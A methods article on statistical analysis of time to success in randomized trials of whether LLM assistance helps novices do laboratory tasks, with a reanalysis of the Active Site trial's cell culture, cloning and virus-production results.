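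In the per-protocol set, 79.7% of the LLM arm and 62.5% of the internet arm succeeded in cell culture, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Among everyone randomized, the difference just missed significance (P = 0.059). Analyzing only the people who attended can bias the comparison, because attendance comes after randomization and AI may affect it. It is reassuring that the two arms lost almost the same number of people, but they may not have lost the same sort of people.

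### Ranking failures below every success

Alternatively, the analyst can rank all participants from fastest to slowest and compare the two arms' ranks. Participants who never succeeded go at the bottom, so the analyst doesn't have to assign them a time.

Lachin (1999), in *Worst-Rank Score Analysis with Informatively Missing Observations in Clinical Trials*, worked out when it is valid to give missing outcomes the worst rank. His example is a trial of the heart drug vesnarinone that measured how long 80 patients could exercise at weeks 4, 8 and 12. Six patients died of heart disease before week 12, five of them on placebo, and two more placebo patients became too ill to exercise. When Lachin ignored the missing measurements, the drug's advantage was not statistically significant (z = 1.22, where 1.96 is the usual threshold). When he gave those eight patients the worst rank, it was (z = 2.19).

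Pairing each person in one of the invented ten-person arms with each person in the other gives 100 pairs. The AI participant ranks ahead in 48 pairs, the internet participant in 30, and 22 are ties. The result reverses if the analyst compares only participants who succeeded. That leaves 28 pairs, of which the internet participant is ahead in 18, the AI participant is ahead in 6, and 4 are ties.

The bottom rank is correct for a participant still trying at the horizon, because she would have taken longer than anyone who succeeded within the trial. Giving that rank to someone who left on day 15 assumes that she would have taken longer too. Lachin warns that the bottom rank may be a poor choice when a missing result suggests only a below-average outcome. He also treated measurements missing because of a heart transplant as missing by chance, since the timing depended on finding a donor. A participant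 who moves to another city is arguably a similar case.

Critics of the heart trials objected that counting dead patients as having the worst quality of life guarantees that a drug which extends life will also seem to make people feel better. Lachin replied that the test assesses survival and the measured outcome jointly, to detect whether a treatment improves one without making the other worse. The test is unlikely to detect a difference if a treatment improves one and harms the other, but he considers such treatments of little interest. They may be of more interest in trials of AI assistance, because an LLM could help more novices succeed while its long answers slow down people who would have succeeded anyway, and a combined rank would hide both effects.

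Participants who fail needn't all share the same rank. Lachin also describes a version that ranks patients who died early below those who died later. In a laboratory trial, departure date would be a bad way to rank failures, since someone who leaves on day 40 isn't necessarily closer to success than someone who leaves on day 10. Ranking failures by the furthest step they reached would be better, so that a participant who completed two passages ranks above one who never thawed her cells. But the analysis would then measure progress as well as speed. Whether or not failures are tied, this kind of analysis doesn't estimate how many days AI saves.

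### "Never" and "not yet"

Some participants might never succeed, however long the trial lasted. *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) reviews methods for data in which some people never experience the event. The term "cure" comes from medicine, where a cured patient will never die of the disease. In an uplift trial, the "cured" participants are those who will never succeed.

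A mixture cure model divides the population into two groups. If a share π would never succeed, the share of everyone who has not succeeded by time *t* is

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_u(t)$$

Here $S_u(t)$ is the share who have not yet succeeded among those who eventually would. It falls to zero over time, and the curve levels off at π. The analyst can model AI's effects on π and $S_u(t)$ separately, to estimate both whether AI enables more people to succeed and whether those who succeed do so faster.

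A short trial can hardly support this separation. Suppose that 60% of participants have a 5% chance of succeeding each day. In one scenario the other 40% have no chance, and in the other they have a 0.2% chance each day (all invented figures).

| Share who have succeeded by | If 40% never succeed | If 40% are very slow |
|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | 55% | 59% |
| Day 100 | 60% | 67% |
| Day 365 | 60% | 81% |

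In an arm of 76 people, the two scenarios differ by about three successes at day 50, which could easily be due to chance. After a year, they differ by 21 percentage points. If an analyst had data only up to day 50, their conclusion about which scenario was right would depend mostly on the model they chose.

A long flat stretch at the end of the curve is the usual evidence that some people will never succeed. In a laboratory trial, the curve can also flatten because participants move to another task or stop trying early when they know the trial is about to end.

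Cure models can lead to the same error as averaging only the successes. In the ten-person arms, the AI arm has three extra successes, all late. A cure model could suggest that AI lowers π but slows the people who are able to succeed. That would be wrong if the three late people would never have succeeded without help. Comparing $S_u(t)$ between arms means comparing people who can succeed with AI to people who can succeed without it, and randomization didn't make those groups alike.

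Whether someone would "never" succeed also depends on the help available. In the cloning task, one correct answer from a newer model could have given participants who kept using the wrong DNA fragments a chance to succeed. π is therefore best read as the share who would not succeed under the trial's conditions. An eight-week trial should probably report the share of participants who had not succeeded by the horizon and use a cure model only as an exploratory analysis.

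### Optimistic and conservative bounds from IVF

When nobody knows how participants who left would have done, an analyst can calculate the result under extreme assumptions. Fertility researchers do this for in vitro fertilization (IVF) because many couples stop treatment before they succeed.

*Cumulative Live-Birth Rates after In Vitro Fertilization* (Malizia, Hacker and Penzias, 2009) followed 6,164 women who began treatment at one large center between 2000 and 2005. It analyzed up to six cycles, partly because many patients in Massachusetts had insurance that covered six. The optimistic estimate censors women who didn't return, which assumes they would have had the same chance of a live birth as women who did. The conservative estimate assumes they had no chance.

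An analyst can recalculate both rates from the number of women treated and the number of live births in each cycle. The conservative rate is the total number of live births divided by 6,164. The optimistic rate is a Kaplan–Meier estimate with cycles in place of days.

| Cycle | Women treated | Live births | Conservative cumulative rate | Optimistic cumulative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,164 | 1,511 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
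| 2 | 3,837 | 784 | 37.2% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 2,228 | 475 | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| 4 | 1,170 | 221 | 48.5% | 61.7% |
| 5 | 573 | 99 | 50.1% | 68.3% |
| 6 | 276 | 36 | 50.7% | 72.4% |

These match the published figures of 45% and 53% after three cycles and 51% and 72% after six. The gap grows because more women leave after each failure. After the first cycle, 17.5% of the women without a live birth didn't return for a second, and after the fifth, 42% didn't return for a sixth. A trial with heavy dropout could also report success at an earlier horizon, where the bounds are closer together.

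In total, 2,798 women left without a live birth before a sixth cycle. The optimistic rate is equivalent to assuming that about 1,340 of them, or 48%, would have had a live birth if they had continued.

Malizia and colleagues checked the optimistic assumption by comparing women who returned with women who didn't. For cycles two to four, those who didn't return tended to be older and to have produced fewer eggs, so the optimistic rate is probably too high. The conservative rate is probably too low, because some women who didn't return may have conceived naturally or at another clinic. If the women who didn't return had half the chance that the optimistic rate assumes, the cumulative rate after six cycles would be 62%. Luke, Brown and colleagues used the same two assumptions with national US data from 2004 to 2009.

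A participant who leaves a trial usually can't continue in another laboratory. The conservative figure, which counts people who leave before succeeding as failures, is therefore exact for how many people succeeded within the trial. It is only a lower bound on how many would have succeeded if everyone had stayed.

### Bounds on a difference between arms

The bounds on the difference between two arms come from assuming that everyone who left one arm would have succeeded and everyone who left the other would have failed, and then the reverse. In the Active Site trial, 10 people in the internet arm and 11 in the LLM arm were outside the per-protocol set and had not succeeded in cell culture. Treating all of their outcomes as unknown gives the widest possible bounds, but it overstates the uncertainty because some of them may have stayed to the end.

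| Which of these 21 people would have succeeded | Internet arm | LLM arm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points |
| All | 68.4% | 83.1% | 14.7 points |
| Only those in the internet arm | 68.4% | 68.8% | 0.4 points |
| Only those in the LLM arm | 55.3% | 83.1% | 27.9 points |

Making the same assumption about dropouts in both arms hardly changes the gap in success rates. The LLM arm's lead in cell culture would nearly disappear only if all 10 dropouts in the internet arm would have succeeded and all 11 in the LLM arm would have failed, which is very unlikely. Dropout alone therefore can't explain the lead. Chance still could, because the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6-point gap includes zero (−1.8 to 28.1 points).

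Similar bounds for a difference in days require the date each person left. For the conservative bound, the analyst keeps leavers in the denominator and counts them as unsuccessful until the horizon. For the optimistic bound, the analyst could assume that each leaver would have succeeded as soon as the growth times allowed. That might be the next day for someone whose cells were almost ready, or two weeks later for someone who had just lost a culture. A trial should therefore record the date, the reason and the state of the last attempt when a participant leaves.

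## Choosing the figure that expresses the speed difference

Even when nobody leaves early, a trial's results on speed are two curves, one with AI and one without, but readers want a single number for how much sooner people succeed with AI. Different summary numbers can give very different impressions of the same data.

In the invented ten-person arms used earlier, four people in each arm succeed on days 10, 12, 20 and 30. Three more people in the AI arm succeed on days 40, 45 and 48, and everyone else is still trying on day 50. An analyst could report from these records that AI saved 1.7 days, shortened the task by 35% or raised the daily rate of success by 85%.

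### Median time

The median time to success is the first day on which the Kaplan–Meier curve is at or below 0.5. In the AI arm, that is day 40. The internet arm's curve never falls below 0.6, so that arm has no median, and a paper would list it as "not reached".

In a talk summarized in UroToday's *SUO 2019*, Jennifer Rider said that studies with few events or short follow-up often can't estimate a median. She added that comparisons of medians are less precise than hazard ratios, and that the people who last longest hardly affect a median. In the AI arm, for example, the successes on days 45 and 48 don't affect the median of 40.

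Fixed waits can also turn a small difference in success rates into a large difference in medians. Suppose each attempt takes 12 days, so cultures can pass only on days 12, 24, 36 and 48. If 49% of the internet arm and 51% of the AI arm have succeeded by day 24, and a few more people in the internet arm succeed on day 36, the median is 36 days for the internet arm and 24 days for the AI arm.

### The log-rank test

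The log-rank test asks whether the two curves differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic adds up the differences between the actual successes in the AI arm, $O_i$, and the expected ones, $E_i$, over each day *i* when someone succeeds:

$$z = \frac{\sum_i (O_i - E_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}, \qquad E_i = d_i\,\frac{n_{1i}}{n_i}, \qquad V_i = d_i\,\frac{n_{1i}\,n_{0i}}{n_i^2}\cdot\frac{n_i-d_i}{n_i-1}$$

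Here $d_i$ is the total number of successes in both arms, $n_{1i}$ and $n_{0i}$ are the numbers of people in the AI and internet arms who have not yet succeeded, and $n_i$ is their sum. $V_i$ is the variance, and its last factor allows for several successes on the same day.

On days 10, 12, 20 and 30, each arm has one success, as expected. On day 40, six people in each arm are still trying, so the AI arm's expected number of successes is 0.5, and it has one. It also has one success on each of days 45 and 48, when the expected numbers are 5/11 and 4/10. In total, the AI arm has 7 successes against 5.35 expected, which gives *z* = 1.02 and a one-sided P-value of 0.15.

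The log-rank test's P-value doesn't measure how much faster one group was, because it can be small due to a large effect or a large trial. The test works well when many successes fall on the same day, though it loses some information if those people would otherwise have finished at different times. If every success fell on one day, the test would only compare the two groups' success rates.

### The hazard ratio

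The Cox model supplies a size to go with the test. It assumes that the hazard of success in the AI arm is a constant multiple of the hazard in the internet arm, an assumption that statisticians call proportional hazards. If *HR* is that multiple, the two curves satisfy

$$S_1(t) = S_0(t)^{HR}$$

In an uplift trial the event is success, so help that works gives a hazard ratio above 1. This is the opposite of how the ratio usually reads in medical trials, where the event is usually death and a ratio below 1 means the treatment helps.

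The ten-person arms give a hazard ratio of 1.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 6.3. If hazards were proportional and everyone could continue indefinitely, the odds would be 1.85 to 1 that a random person in the AI arm would finish before a random person in the internet arm.

But the hazards in this example are far from proportional, and a hazard ratio of 1.85 doesn't describe any part of the trial. The arms are identical up to day 30, so the ratio over that period is 1. After day 30 only the AI arm has any successes, so the ratio is infinite.

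A hazard ratio also can't be converted into days saved or additional people who succeed without further information. A ratio of 2 means the success rate rises from 5% to just under 10% if the task is very hard, from 40% to 64% if it is moderately hard, and from 90% to 99% if it is easy. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) gives the example of two cancer trials whose hazard ratios were about equally far from 1, at 1.16 and 0.85. Over five years, however, the arms' average survival differed by about one month in one trial and three and a half months in the other, because far fewer patients died in the trial with the smaller difference.

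As with success per attempt, the hazard ratio between the arms shrinks over time even when AI helps everyone equally, because the AI arm runs out of quick learners sooner. In an invented example, half of each arm would succeed at a rate of 0.10 per day without AI and half at 0.01, and AI doubles both rates. The hazard ratio falls from 2 at the start to about 1.3 by day 10 and 1.1 by day 20.

*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* lists three limitations of hazard ratios: they compare only those who have not yet had the event, the ratio for everyone can differ from the ratio within every subgroup, and the usual model assumes proportional hazards. Differences in success rates at a fixed date have none of these limitations.

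### Restricted mean time

The restricted mean is the average time spent without success up to the horizon τ. If *T* is a participant's time to success, it is the average of whichever is smaller, *T* or τ, and it equals the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve:

$$\mu(\tau) = E[\min(T,\tau)] = \int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt$$

When nobody drops out early, an analyst can calculate it by entering the horizon as the time of everyone who has not succeeded. For the ten-person arms with a 50-day horizon, this gives

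$$\text{Internet arm: } \frac{10+12+20+30+6\times 50}{10} = 37.2 \text{ days}$$

$$\text{AI arm: } \frac{10+12+20+30+40+45+48+3\times 50}{10} = 35.5 \text{ days}$$

These are average times without success during the first 50 days, not average completion times.

The shortcut fails when people leave early. In the five-person example that introduced the Kaplan–Meier curve, one person dropped out on day 15. The area under that curve up to day 50 is 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.533 = 34 days. Entering 50 for the dropout gives 36 days, which is right only if the analyst has decided to count her as a failure. Entering 15 gives 29 days, which is always wrong because it treats leaving as success.

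A restricted mean combines how many people succeed with how soon they do so. Without early dropout, if a share *p* succeed by the horizon and their average time is *m*, then

$$\mu(\tau) = \tau - p\,(\tau - m)$$

In the internet arm, 40% of people succeed, on average 32 days before the horizon. In the AI arm, 70% succeed, on average 20.7 days before it. The higher success rate in the AI arm is largely offset by the successes coming closer to the horizon, so three extra successes among ten people reduce the mean by only 1.7 days.

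In both of these invented trials, the restricted mean is 45 days in the internet arm and 35 in the AI arm, so the same difference in restricted means can come from different kinds of help.

| What AI does | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up people who would succeed anyway | 50% succeed, all on day 40 | 50% succeed, all on day 20 |
| Enables more people to succeed | 25% succeed, all on day 30 | 75% succeed, all on day 30 |

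The formula also explains why restricted means are close to the horizon when few people succeed. If 5% of participants succeed, on average 10 days before the horizon, the restricted mean is half a day below the horizon. For the core sequence of the Active Site trial, both arms' means were within about a day of the 53-day horizon. The difference between them is small mostly because few people succeeded, so it doesn't show that AI had no effect on speed.

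Clustered successes have little effect on the difference in restricted means. In the example where the medians differ by 12 days, two more people in every hundred succeed on day 24 instead of day 36. If the curves are otherwise the same, the restricted means differ by 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 days.

### The time ratio

Accelerated failure time models express the effect as a time ratio, φ, by which AI multiplies everyone's time:

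$$S_1(t) = S_0(t/\varphi)$$

If φ is 0.8 and 30% of the internet arm succeed by day 20, then 30% of the AI arm should succeed by day 16. φ is probably the most natural summary for a project manager, since a value of 0.8 means the work takes 20% less time.

To estimate φ, the analyst has to choose a shape for the distribution of times. The simplest choice is a constant hazard. The average time in an arm is then the total days people spent without success divided by the number of successes. This gives 372/4 = 93 days for the internet arm and 355/7 = 51 days for the AI arm, so φ is 0.55. A Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall over time, gives about 0.65.

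AI shortens the task by either 45% or 35%, depending on the model, and results from twenty people can't show which model is better. Both figures seem too favorable to AI because the first four successes came on the same days in each arm. They depend on assuming that everyone would eventually succeed and on predicting what would happen long after day 50. A smooth distribution starting at day 0 also fits badly when a fixed wait prevents anyone from succeeding in the first two weeks. The time ratio is most useful for tasks that nearly everyone finishes, with time counted from the minimum completion time.

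### The win ratio

An analyst who ranks success first and speed second can report the win ratio, which statisticians developed for heart trials in which death matters more than a hospital stay. The analyst pairs each participant in the AI arm with each participant in the other arm, as in the earlier ranking, and divides the number of pairs the AI arm wins by the number it loses.

In the ten-person arms, the win ratio is 48/30, or 1.6, which leaves out the 22 ties. Splitting the pairs by what decided them is more informative.

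| What decides the pair | AI arm wins | Internet arm wins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of the two succeeded | 42 | 12 | 3.5 |
| Both succeeded, one sooner | 6 | 18 | 0.33 |
| All decided pairs | 48 | 30 | 1.6 |

The 3.5 is the odds ratio for success. The 0.33 compares only people who succeeded, so it has the same flaw as averaging the successes and isn't evidence that AI slows people down. Reporting the two figures separately is still useful because it shows that the AI arm's lead came entirely from the number of successes.

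If hazards are proportional, the win ratio estimates the hazard ratio. Like the hazard ratio, it doesn't express the speed difference in days. It also leaves out ties, which can make an effect look larger when there are many. Counting each tie as half a win for each arm would reduce the win ratio from 1.6 to 59/41, or 1.44. Ties are more common when successes cluster on the same days or when most people fail the task.

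Comparing participants in pairs is attractive partly because the analyst can add rules. For example, a pair could count as a tie if the times differ by less than two days, so that small differences caused by the timetable aren't counted as wins. These rules need to be in the analysis plan, because changing them changes the result.

### How the measures compare

The second column of the next table gives the result for the ten-person arms. Subtracting the minimum completion time from everyone's time and from the horizon for the restricted mean would change only the time ratio.

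| Measure | AI arm against internet arm | Clustered success days | Many non-completers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 days against not reached | Can jump from one cluster to the next | Missing if under half succeed |
| Log-rank test | One-sided P = 0.15 | Allows for ties | Valid but weak |
| Cox hazard ratio | 1.85 | Needs a method for ties | Very imprecise |
| Restricted mean | 1.7 days shorter | Hardly changes | Near the horizon in both arms |
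| Time ratio | 0.55 or 0.65 | Smooth models may fit badly | Relies on extrapolation |
| Win ratio | 1.6 | More ties | Close to the odds ratio for success |

### Choosing the horizon

Only the restricted mean requires the analyst to name a horizon, but the other measures can depend on one too. *Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (2019) points out that the log-rank test, and by extension the hazard ratio, depends on a time window. The ten-person arms would have given these results if the trial had ended on other days.

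| Last day of trial | Success rates, internet and AI | Hazard ratio | Difference in restricted means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40% and 40% | 1.00 | 0 days |
| 42 | 40% and 50% | 1.25 | 0.2 days |
| 46 | 40% and 60% | 1.53 | 0.7 days |
| 50 | 40% and 70% | 1.85 | 1.7 days |
| 100, with no more successes | 40% and 70% | 1.85 | 16.7 days |

In the last row, nobody succeeds after day 48, but each day added to the horizon still adds 0.3 days to the difference, because the share of participants who have finished is 30 percentage points higher in the AI arm. Both 1.7 and 16.7 days are correct, but for different horizons, so readers can't tell what a paper means by "days saved" unless it states the horizon.

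In an uplift trial where everyone starts together, the planned last day is usually the natural horizon. An analyst could add an earlier horizon, such as the halfway point, to show whether the difference appeared early or late. If participants' clocks start on different days, the horizon shouldn't extend past the time when both arms still have participants under observation.

Some rules for choosing the horizon from the data are risky. *Quantifying treatment differences* discusses stopping at the earlier of the two arms' last events and notes that this can work poorly when an effect is delayed. In the ten-person arms, that rule would set the horizon at day 30, when the internet arm had its last success, and the difference between the arms would be zero.

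Royston and Parmar worry that researchers will choose the horizon that gives the most significant result. They suggest planning a trial around the horizon that requires the fewest participants. In a design based on an ovarian cancer trial with up to eight years of follow-up, the best horizon was 7.5 years if the treatment effect was constant and 4.3 years if it faded. The exact choice mattered little, since moving the horizon by up to a year either way never required more than nine extra patients.

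### The case for the restricted mean, and against it

Royston and Parmar conclude that the hazard ratio can't be recommended as a general measure of treatment effect and that the restricted mean may be a practical alternative. Their main reasons are that the restricted mean can be interpreted in units of time and is valid whether or not hazards are proportional. Uno, Claggett and colleagues similarly encourage researchers who know little in advance about how an effect will develop to specify a measure that doesn't depend on a model (*Moving Beyond the Hazard Ratio in Quantifying the Between-Group Difference*, 2014).

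Royston and Parmar also simulated 5,000 trials for each of several designs. When hazards were proportional, the restricted mean and the log-rank test each detected the effect in about 90% of trials. When the treatment effect appeared early and then faded, the restricted mean still detected it in about 90% of trials, but the log-rank test detected it in only 81% to 84%.

When the effect comes late, the log-rank test can instead be more sensitive than a comparison of restricted means. In the ten-person arms, the difference in restricted means is 1.7 days with a standard error of about 7.5, so *z* is 0.23, compared with 1.02 for the log-rank test. Successes near the horizon count fully in the log-rank test but hardly change the area under the curve.

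In an uplift trial, the effect of AI could fade if the internet arm catches up through repeated attempts. It could also be delayed if AI mainly helps people diagnose their first failures, or if better models come out during the trial, as they did in the Active Site trial.

In *Ratio and Difference of Average Hazard with Survival Weight*, Uno and Horiguchi propose a compromise, which is to take the share of participants who have had the event by the horizon and divide it by the restricted mean. For the ten-person arms, this gives 0.4/37.2, or 1.1% per day, in the internet arm and 0.7/35.5, or 2.0% per day, in the AI arm. The ratio is 1.83, close to the hazard ratio, but the calculation doesn't assume proportional hazards. They report that this method has almost the same power as the Cox model when hazards are proportional, and sometimes more when the effect is delayed.

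An analyst can use one method to test for an effect and another to describe its size. Freidlin and Korn (2019) distinguish these two tasks in *Methods for Accommodating Nonproportional Hazards in Clinical Trials*. An uplift trial could reasonably use the log-rank test to test for an effect and the restricted mean to describe its size, provided the plan specifies both in advance. If the two results conflict, the curves should show why.

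### What to report beside it

For a task that a fair share of participants in both arms complete, the difference in restricted means is probably the best main figure. It needs the two success rates at the horizon directly beside it, because otherwise readers can't tell whether AI made people faster or helped more of them succeed. In the ten-person arms, "1.7 days shorter" alone makes it look as if AI did almost nothing. "1.7 days shorter over 50 days, with success rates of 70% and 40%" is much more informative. With so few people, though, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in means runs from about 16 days shorter to 13 days longer.

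The paper should also plot both full curves, with the number of people still under observation at several dates. Success rates at one or two earlier dates help readers with a different deadline. *Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* notes recommendations to report the difference or ratio of restricted means, either as the main outcome or alongside the hazard ratio. The hazard ratio is still worth giving because other researchers may want to combine it with results from other trials. Medians are useful too when both arms reach them.

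If hardly anyone is likely to finish, no measure of time should be the main outcome. The success rate or the furthest step reached will be more informative.

### Power depends on successes

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For the log-rank test and the Cox model, power depends mainly on the number of people who succeed, *D*, and only indirectly on the number who take part. Royston and Parmar note that the variance of the log hazard ratio is, to a good approximation, proportional to 1/*D*. With arms of equal size, the variance is about 4/*D*, so the standard error is about 2/√*D*.

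A one-sided test with a 5% error rate requires an estimate at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For the estimate to clear that bar 90% of the time, the true value has to be another 1.282 standard errors higher, or 2.93 in total. The smallest hazard ratio that the trial can reliably detect is therefore

$$HR \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{2.93 \times 2}{\sqrt{D}}\right) \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{5.85}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

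For a two-sided test, 5.85 in the formula becomes 6.48. With a hazard ratio of 0.75, the number of events required is then about 507, close to the roughly 510 that Royston and Parmar give for a standard cancer trial.

The published results of the Active Site trial imply the following numbers of successes in the two arms together.

| Task | Successes among 153 people | Smallest hazard ratio detectable with 90% power |
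|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 9 | 7.0 |
| RNA quantification | 13 | 5.1 |
| Virus production | 23 | 3.4 |
| Molecular cloning | 26 | 3.1 |
| Cell culture | 95 | 1.8 |
| Micropipetting | 122 | 1.7 |

The approximation is crude for the top rows. With nine successes, the trial could reliably detect an effect on the speed of the core sequence only if AI raised the hazard about sevenfold. At the same success rates, doubling the number of participants would have produced about 18 successes, still only enough to detect a hazard ratio of 4.0.

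Even for cell culture, which had 95 successes, the trial had only about a 63% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.5. Reliably detecting a ratio that small requires about 208 successes, more than the number of people in the trial. Detecting a ratio of 2 requires about 71.

For restricted means, power depends on how much people's times vary. With *n* people per arm, no early dropout and a standard deviation of σ days in each arm, the smallest difference that the same one-sided test can reliably detect is 2.93 × σ × √(2/*n*). The published cell culture confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 16 days, so with 76 people per arm, the trial could reliably detect a difference of at least about 7.6 days. Detecting a 6-day difference with 90% power would have taken about 120 people per arm.

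### What the Active Site trial planned for

Hong and colleagues expected more than the nine successes their trial produced. Before the trial, they simulated the core sequence using assumed success rates for each task and a moderate correlation (0.40) between success in cell culture and in virus production. This correlation makes success at all three tasks more common. The researchers used rates of 18.8% for the internet arm and 40.4% for the LLM arm, but if the tasks were independent, the assumed rates would multiply to 13% and 31%.

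| Task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, observed | LLM arm, assumed | LLM arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Detecting a difference between assumed completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4% with 90% power and a one-sided 5% test requires about 75 people per arm. The researchers aimed for 160 people to allow for dropout and enrolled 153. At the assumed rates, about 45 people would have completed the core sequence, enough to detect a hazard ratio of 2.4. If hazards are proportional, those rates correspond to a ratio of about 2.5, so the sample was large enough to detect the assumed difference.

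The internet arm did almost exactly as well in cell culture as the plan assumed. The plan failed because cloning and virus production were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. In the companion survey, forecasters' predictions for the core sequence were 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm, lower than the planners' but still far too high.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards, from the internet arm's observed rate, that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 for completing the core sequence and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. They recommend running larger pilots or giving participants more time to finish. A pilot can help with this planning even without an AI arm, because the internet arm's success rate is the hardest number to guess. If ten novices with the internet try a task and none succeeds, the designer should probably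 choose an easier task or an earlier milestone before enrolling 150 people.

### When to simulate instead

The power formula works reasonably well if many people succeed, hazards are roughly proportional and everyone can start at the same time. But the number of successes is an input to the formula, and in a laboratory trial it depends on how many attempts fit before the horizon and whether people learn from their failures.

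Suppose a planner expects 160 people to make up to four attempts each, with a 25% chance of success every time. About 109 should succeed, so the smallest detectable hazard ratio is about 1.8. If instead half of the participants have a plan that can't work and never change it, as in the earlier example, only 75 succeed and the smallest detectable ratio rises to 2.0. The success rate at the first attempt is 25% in both cases, so a short pilot wouldn't reveal which case applies.

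A simulation can include these details. The designer draws a skill level for each simulated participant, then generates her attempts. Each attempt has a chance of success, a duration for success and for failure, and, if it fails, a time to diagnose what went wrong. The laboratory timetable determines when each attempt can continue, and a participant can't start a gated task until she has passed the one before it. Her probability of leaving the trial rises after each failure. The designer analyzes the simulated trial exactly as planned for the real one and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs with a significant result is the estimated power.

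*CONFIRMS Simulation Study Protocol* (2022) describes a similar approach for clinical trials in which hazards aren't proportional. It simulates recruitment, event, censoring and, where relevant, withdrawal times for each participant, then measures each method's bias, its false positive rate and how often its confidence intervals contain the true value. An uplift trial needs the same checks, so the designer should also run the simulation with an AI that has no effect. If more than 5% of those runs give a significant result, the planned test is unreliable for this kind of data.

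Five thousand runs are usually enough, since by Royston and Parmar's figures the uncertainty in an estimated power of 90% is then less than one percentage point. The assumptions are a much larger source of error, so the simulation should cover a pessimistic case in which novices succeed perhaps a third as often as expected, as roughly happened in the internet arm of the Active Site trial's core sequence.

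## What published trials found about time and attempts

The Active Site trial is the only laboratory trial of AI assistance that has published times to success in enough detail for these analyses. The Los Alamos pilot provides a day-by-day record of ten people's attempts. Cell culture is the only task in either study with reasonably good evidence that AI helped people succeed sooner, and more than half of that effect seems to come from more people succeeding at all.

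### Times to success in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues report a restricted mean for every task and for the core sequence, in days.

| Task | Horizon | Internet arm | LLM arm | Difference (95% CI) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 53.17 | 14.53 | 11.28 | −3.25 (−10.17 to 3.67) | 0.36 |
| Cell culture | 53.18 | 39.30 | 33.29 | −6.02 (−11.05 to −0.98) | 0.02 |
| Molecular cloning | 44.38 | 41.80 | 42.21 | 0.41 (−1.51 to 2.33) | 0.68 |
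| Virus production | 39.38 | 37.02 | 35.61 | −1.41 (−4.01 to 1.19) | 0.29 |
| RNA quantification | 23.38 | 22.86 | 22.09 | −0.77 (−1.88 to 0.34) | 0.18 |
| Core sequence | 53.01 | 51.93 | 52.04 | 0.11 (−1.30 to 1.52) | 0.88 |

Cell culture is the only row whose confidence interval excludes zero. The P-values are consistent with the intervals, so they are almost certainly two-sided. The log-rank P-values in the next table are one-sided, so they are about half the size of two-sided P-values for the same data.

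| Task | Median days, internet | Median days, LLM | Log-rank P | Median attempts, internet | Median attempts, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 3.07 | 2.04 | 0.016 | 8 | 5 |
| Cell culture | 45.19 | 31.12 | 0.012 | 4 | 3 |
| Molecular cloning | Not reached | Not reached | 0.32 | 2 | 2 |
| Virus production | Not reached | Not reached | 0.13 | 2 | 2 |
| RNA quantification | Not reached | Not reached | 0.18 | 2 | 2 |

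The P-value of 0.32 for cloning looks odd because the internet arm did slightly better at that task, so a one-sided test of whether the LLM arm was faster should give a value above 0.5. The published figure is probably half of a two-sided P-value, in which case the correct one-sided value is about 0.68. Neither value is close to significance, so the conclusions don't change.

The median times to success in cell culture are 14 days apart, more than twice the difference in restricted means, but the difference in medians is less reliable. Only 55% of the internet arm succeeded, so that arm reached 50% success late, when a few more or fewer successes could have moved its median by a week or more. The confidence interval for that median starts at day 35 and has no upper limit, while the LLM arm's runs from day 21 to day 42.

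### More people or the same people sooner

Hong and colleagues write that the LLM arm succeeded in cell culture "approximately six days earlier". That isn't quite what a difference in restricted means shows, because the figure also reflects how many people succeeded. The formula from the previous section separates the two. If *p* is the success rate, μ the restricted mean and τ the horizon, the average success came on day

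$$m = \tau - \frac{\tau-\mu}{p}$$

This gives an average of about day 28 for the internet arm (53.18 − 13.88/0.553) and about day 24 for the LLM arm (53.18 − 19.89/0.688). So the people who succeeded with an LLM did so about four days earlier, on average, than those who succeeded without one.

The same numbers give a rough split of the six days. An average success came about 27 days before the horizon, and the LLM arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher. Multiplying the two gives 3.7 days due to more people succeeding. The remaining 2.3 days are due to earlier successes.

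The people who succeeded in the two arms aren't comparable, so the four-day difference isn't a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds people up. But the figures are hard to explain unless there was some speedup. If the LLMs had only added successes, without changing anyone else's finishing time, about 43 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would have succeeded anyway, on day 28 on average. The ten extra people would then have had to succeed before day 10 on average to bring the average for all 53 down to day 24. That is unlikely for people who couldn't have done the task at all without help, especially with three passages to complete.

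This arithmetic ignores early dropout. The success rates count people who left early as failures, while the restricted means censor them, so combining the two is slightly inexact. For example, if the Kaplan–Meier estimate of success in the internet arm were 60% instead of 55.3%, the average day of success would move from 28 to 30. Accounting for dropout would also move the LLM arm's average later, and the gap between the arms could grow or shrink. Anyone with the trial's data could settle this by reading the final success estimates from the two Kaplan–Meier curves.

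As calculated earlier, the LLM arm's restricted mean is 0.85 times the internet arm's. Subtracting an invented minimum completion time of 9 days from both means lowers the ratio to 0.80.

Hong and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests why AI assistance helped with cell culture but not with cloning. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. For cloning, the models had to analyze DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong.

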